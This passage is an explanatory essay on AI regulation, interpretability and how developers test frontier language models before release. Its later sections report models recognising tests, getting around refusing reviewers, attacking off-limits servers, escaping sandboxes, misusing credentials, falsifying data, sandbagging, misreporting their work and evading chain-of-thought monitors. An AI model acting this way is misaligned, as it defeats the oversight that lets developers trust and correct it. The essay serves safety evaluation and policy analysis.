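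It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Under the amended Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. Read literally, this means the right in Article 86 already exists. But that right depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which is in a section postponed to December 2027.

People in the EU already have a related right under data protection law when a decision is fully automated. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. A counterfactual explanation could therefore meet this duty if it is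 faithful to the model.

In the United States, a bank can face both kinds of duty over the same credit model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, concerns the model as a whole. It recommends three kinds of check:

- **Conceptual soundness:** experts examine the model's design, assumptions and data. If they can't usefully evaluate the theory behind a model, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical.
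- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as which borrowers repaid.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Explanation is therefore one option among several for validating a bank's model. The guidance replaces a 2011 version and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents as too new and fast-changing. The OCC, one of the other two regulators, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

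Medical device rules also focus on performance. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of AI-enabled devices to describe their training and test data, report results for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. Under separate FDA guidance, a manufacturer can get advance approval for certain changes, such as retraining on new data, if it specifies how it will test them.

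Under US law, some software that makes recommendations to doctors might not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. A usable explanation can therefore determine which rules apply. The breast cancer classifier could not qualify for this exemption, because it excludes software that analyses medical images.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to requiring both kinds of evidence. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning combines assurance of the training process with two forms of explainability. One helps engineers and accident investigators understand a system's behaviour, and the other gives pilots and other users information they can act on during operation. EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

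### Interpretable models or thorough validation

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where mistakes can seriously harm people, developers should use models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. An explanation of a complex model cannot match the model completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell whether the next patient is among them.

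Rudin also disputes that complex models are always more accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. On data from Florida, a few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. She expects such simple models to exist for many problems, because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. She therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

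A readable model would have made the leaked ID hard to miss, because anyone checking it would have objected to a rule like "if the ID starts with 9, predict cancer". But Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and a scan consists of millions of pixels. Her group has also built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but a person still has to judge what each part and its matching example have in common.

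People do not always use a readable model well. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which greater transparency did not necessarily help people understand a model and could make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has never required a full explanation of how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanation methods cannot show whether a particular decision is right, and that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation in varied groups of patients.

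Validation can indeed reveal a fault without an explanation. If the company tested its classifier at ten hospitals with different numbering systems, the results would be poor, and no hospital would need to know about the ID to reject it. Validation also gives a limit on how often the model fails. If it makes no errors on *n* independent test patients, the 95% upper limit *p* on its error rate satisfies

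$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The company would therefore need about 3,000 patients without a single error to claim an error rate below one in 1,000. This limit holds only if future patients resemble those in the test. Suppose all ten hospitals belonged to one region, which sends suspected cancer cases to centres whose patient IDs start with 9. If the classifier relied on that digit, it would pass the test and then fail when the region renumbered its patients.

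The comparison with aspirin is limited because the drug stays the same after its trials and human bodies change little, whereas hospitals regularly replace scanners, update software and reorganise records. If a hospital knows which cues its classifier uses, it can judge which of these changes matter. If it has only validation results to go on, it has to test the classifier again after any change that might affect the inputs, even one that seems unrelated to cancer.

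## What developers check before releasing the most capable language models

No test set covers everything people do with the most capable language models, which includes writing software, managing email and looking for security flaws, often over many hours. A model may also pick up signs that a task is a test and then act differently than it would for a customer. A hospital's scan classifier is easier to test because the hospital can list the kinds of patient it will be used on, and the classifier processes a scan the same way whether it comes from a test set or the clinic.

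Some staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried out a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole runs before it let staff use the model again.

### When a model recognises a test

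Developers usually measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested by counting the runs in which its written reasoning mentions that it is probably in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that training two OpenAI models not to act covertly also made them mention being tested more often. The organisations also found that the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test.

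The rates have since become high. Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's figures for Astra, which OpenAI released that September. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Anthropic's models show a similar trend. In June 2026, Anthropic found significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. In November, Claude Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, mentioned suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

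A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate *r* when it does not. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the developer measures

$$\text{measured rate} = (1 - a)\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\text{measured rate}}{1 - a}.$$

With *a* = 0.411, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.7%, which is a modest error. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. If it recognised 99% of the tests, the same 1% would mean that it misbehaved every time it believed the situation was real. These calculations assume that the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises. That assumption is extreme, but the developer can't rule it out from the test results.

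A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may be careless with a system it thinks isn't real. OpenAI therefore likens tests that a model recognises to tests whose questions it saw during training. In both cases, the score may no longer measure what the developer intended.

### Behavioural tests

OpenAI tested whether Astra respects limits on what it may do, and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model did the wrong thing. The first four tests used the highest effort setting or placed the models in situations designed to provoke failure, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

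| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning or an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server while working on a nearly impossible security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions that it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
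| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned to pass them specifically. It created the third in response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on this third test is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted servers.

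To get closer to real use, OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each complete that turn. Another language model imitated the tools' responses. A monitoring program then graded each result from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

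The simulation was fairly realistic. A judging model asked to pick the real run from a pair wrongly chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned one. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check cannot account for suspicions that the models did not write down.

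Outside testers were more cautious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by slipping malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the network might be fake. If it attacks only when the network is fake, the result is much less worrying. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers overstepped their limits after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

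Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one test, the model labelled data for a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained how false data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. This suggests a true rate below about 0.015%, but only for runs like these. Because Astra so often recognised tests and the testing period was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers and users intend.

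OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol and released it. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached a broadly similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, and the model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though it also helped most often with legitimate security work. That finding concerns misuse by people, which a developer can partly block with filters, rather than what the model does on its own.

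Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" until the end of the summer. It raised the rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because incidents during security tests, which nobody had planned as alignment tests, had made the company less certain.

By November, the results had improved again. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement is less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that these suspicions make the model's real-world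 behaviour harder to predict.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is the easiest explanation of a model's behaviour to obtain, and the developer can have another model read it for signs of cheating. If a coding agent writes that it will hard-code the expected outputs to pass the tests, the monitoring model can catch a plan that the finished code might not reveal. But a model's output may not depend on its written reasoning, so researchers have to test whether that reasoning is faithful, as they would for any other explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers had co-signed a 2025 paper that described monitoring the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents.

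OpenAI measures how useful this reasoning is by giving a monitor a question about a run, such as whether a hint influenced the answer, and comparing its verdict with the truth. The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = (\text{share of real cases flagged}) \times (\text{share of innocent cases left alone}).$$

A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

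When the monitor was given only the written reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and this was generally also true when it was given the actions too. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. In several tests, the gap shrank or disappeared when Astra reasoned at length, but in others, longer reasoning did not help. In one set of health questions, for example, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if the opinion had played no part.

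Astra can also change how it writes its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following a rule about how to write their reasoning. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, the rule was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer, so the passage didn't show how it had reached that answer.

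The next experiments tested whether Astra could use these abilities to escape detection. Researchers gave it an ordinary programming task and a second task, such as switching off monitoring, that it was told to hide. Astra evaded monitors that had access only to its reasoning much more often than Sol did. A sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions caught nearly every case. OpenAI's production system was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. When told to do badly on a test, Astra could also do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance.

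OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else, so harmful tasks that require long reasoning should still leave evidence in what it writes. However, Astra can now do more without writing out its reasoning, so fewer harmful tasks require written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents these findings as a trend to take seriously and calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI says that if later models decline in the same way, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without a new way to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

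OpenAI released Astra anyway because its behavioural tests showed better alignment. But the monitor in the simulated deployment judged misbehaviour largely from Astra's written reasoning, which weakens this argument. If that reasoning revealed less, the monitor may have missed more misbehaviour, which could explain some of the drop from 73 serious flags to 34. Astra's recognition of tests may also be undercounted, since a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention that it is being tested. Tests in which OpenAI could check the outcome directly, such as whether Astra attacked the off-limits server, do not have this weakness.

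### Examining internal values

Internal values could show what a model leaves out of its reasoning. Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal values.

In tests, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic reports that the model's internal values represented these actions as transgressive as it took them. This affects the repair, because a model needs better information about where a boundary lies if it fails to notice it, but different training if it notices and continues. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognised a test, so rates based on written remarks understate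 how often at least this model recognises tests.

Neither finding was the sole basis for a release decision. Anthropic compared Mythos 5's behaviour with that of earlier models and judged it better aligned than most of them but slightly less aligned than one. For Mythos 5.2, the company lists interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to written reasoning, including monitoring internal values.

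### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, gives two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. These accounts all rely on one Wall Street Journal article and give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short.

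OpenAI did not need to know why the model behaved this way to decide against releasing it. The company planned to investigate the cause afterwards, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Developers need an explanation of a model's behaviour when they try to fix it. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within bounds. If the same part of the training had made the model both more persistent and more likely to overstep its bounds, removing that part would make the model somewhat less useful. If the two changes had separate causes, OpenAI could correct the overstepping and keep the persistence. More behavioural tests can show whether a fix worked, but they are a slow way to find out which fix to try.

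OpenAI also seems to have given more weight to a model's behaviour than to its monitorability. It released Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved worse in tests.

### Safety cases before training continues

Testing a model just before release is too late to catch some risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would delay its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment.

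A month later, OpenAI proposed practices for the whole industry, which the Indian Express describes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. During alignment training, developers would remove flawed tasks and penalise models that exploit loopholes. They would also contain models in sandboxes that they repeatedly attack to find gaps, and use live monitoring that can pause a run and alert a person. OpenAI also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and halt if the rate passes a set threshold. The automated graders used in training should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

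The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies to a given context. This is also a difficulty for general-purpose language models, which, unlike aircraft, have no known context.

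OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring most during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar form of argument. It divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The latter claim is supported partly by Anthropic's own alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, the assessment would support the claim less well, and readers can see which part of the argument is weakened.

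On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed industry-wide limits on capability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each limit. As Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. To locate the limits, they suggest using perplexity together with other evaluations. For a text of *n* tokens, to which the model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*,

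$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the number. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but it is a doubtful basis for a shared rule. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

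### Whether release should require internal evidence

Critics argue that behaviour and written reasoning cannot support the conclusions developers draw from them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes three objections to one of Anthropic's assessments: monitors miss reasoning that never appears in the text, the assessment underestimates the model's recognition of tests, and most of the evaluating models come from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its blind spots. The paper argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Astra strengthens the first objection because its reasoning reveals less than Sol's did.

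OpenAI's decisions reflect the other view, that good behaviour in varied tests is the main protection and monitoring a second one. The best evidence for this view is that monitors with access to Astra's actions caught nearly all of its attempted sabotage. Seriously damaging actions are usually visible, whatever the model was computing at the time. The approach is weakest against deliberate underperformance, which even specialised monitors missed in OpenAI's tests. If a model deliberately did poor work on safety research, for example, its actions would look like honest mistakes.

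Some experienced readers of system cards accept the overall conclusions without internal evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that its November models pose a low misalignment risk, but he complains that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition whether a model has crossed a threshold. Adding internal evidence would not solve that problem unless the developer said beforehand which result would stop a release.

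With today's methods, developers could not reliably meet a general requirement to show that a model's internal values contain nothing dangerous. Attribution graphs, for example, can miss dangerous mechanisms, so a dangerous model could pass an inspection that relied on them.

A narrower requirement is more reasonable. If a developer's argument depends on a model behaving well in tests, the developer could look for the model's internal representation of "this is a test", suppress it, and run the tests again. If the model then behaved much worse, the original scores would be poor evidence about real use. If it behaved the same, the scores would deserve more trust, provided the suppression had worked. The result would need careful interpretation, since changing internal values can alter behaviour for other reasons. But unlike more tests of the same kind, this check would address the doubt that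 led Apollo to draw no conclusion from Astra's low rates.

Outsiders could check such a result only with access to the model's internal values. A proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might make this possible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants the law to require assessments of alignment and monitoring before training or internal use begins, and to require independent evaluators with access like that of employees. Regulators could then block a model whose risks they considered unacceptable.
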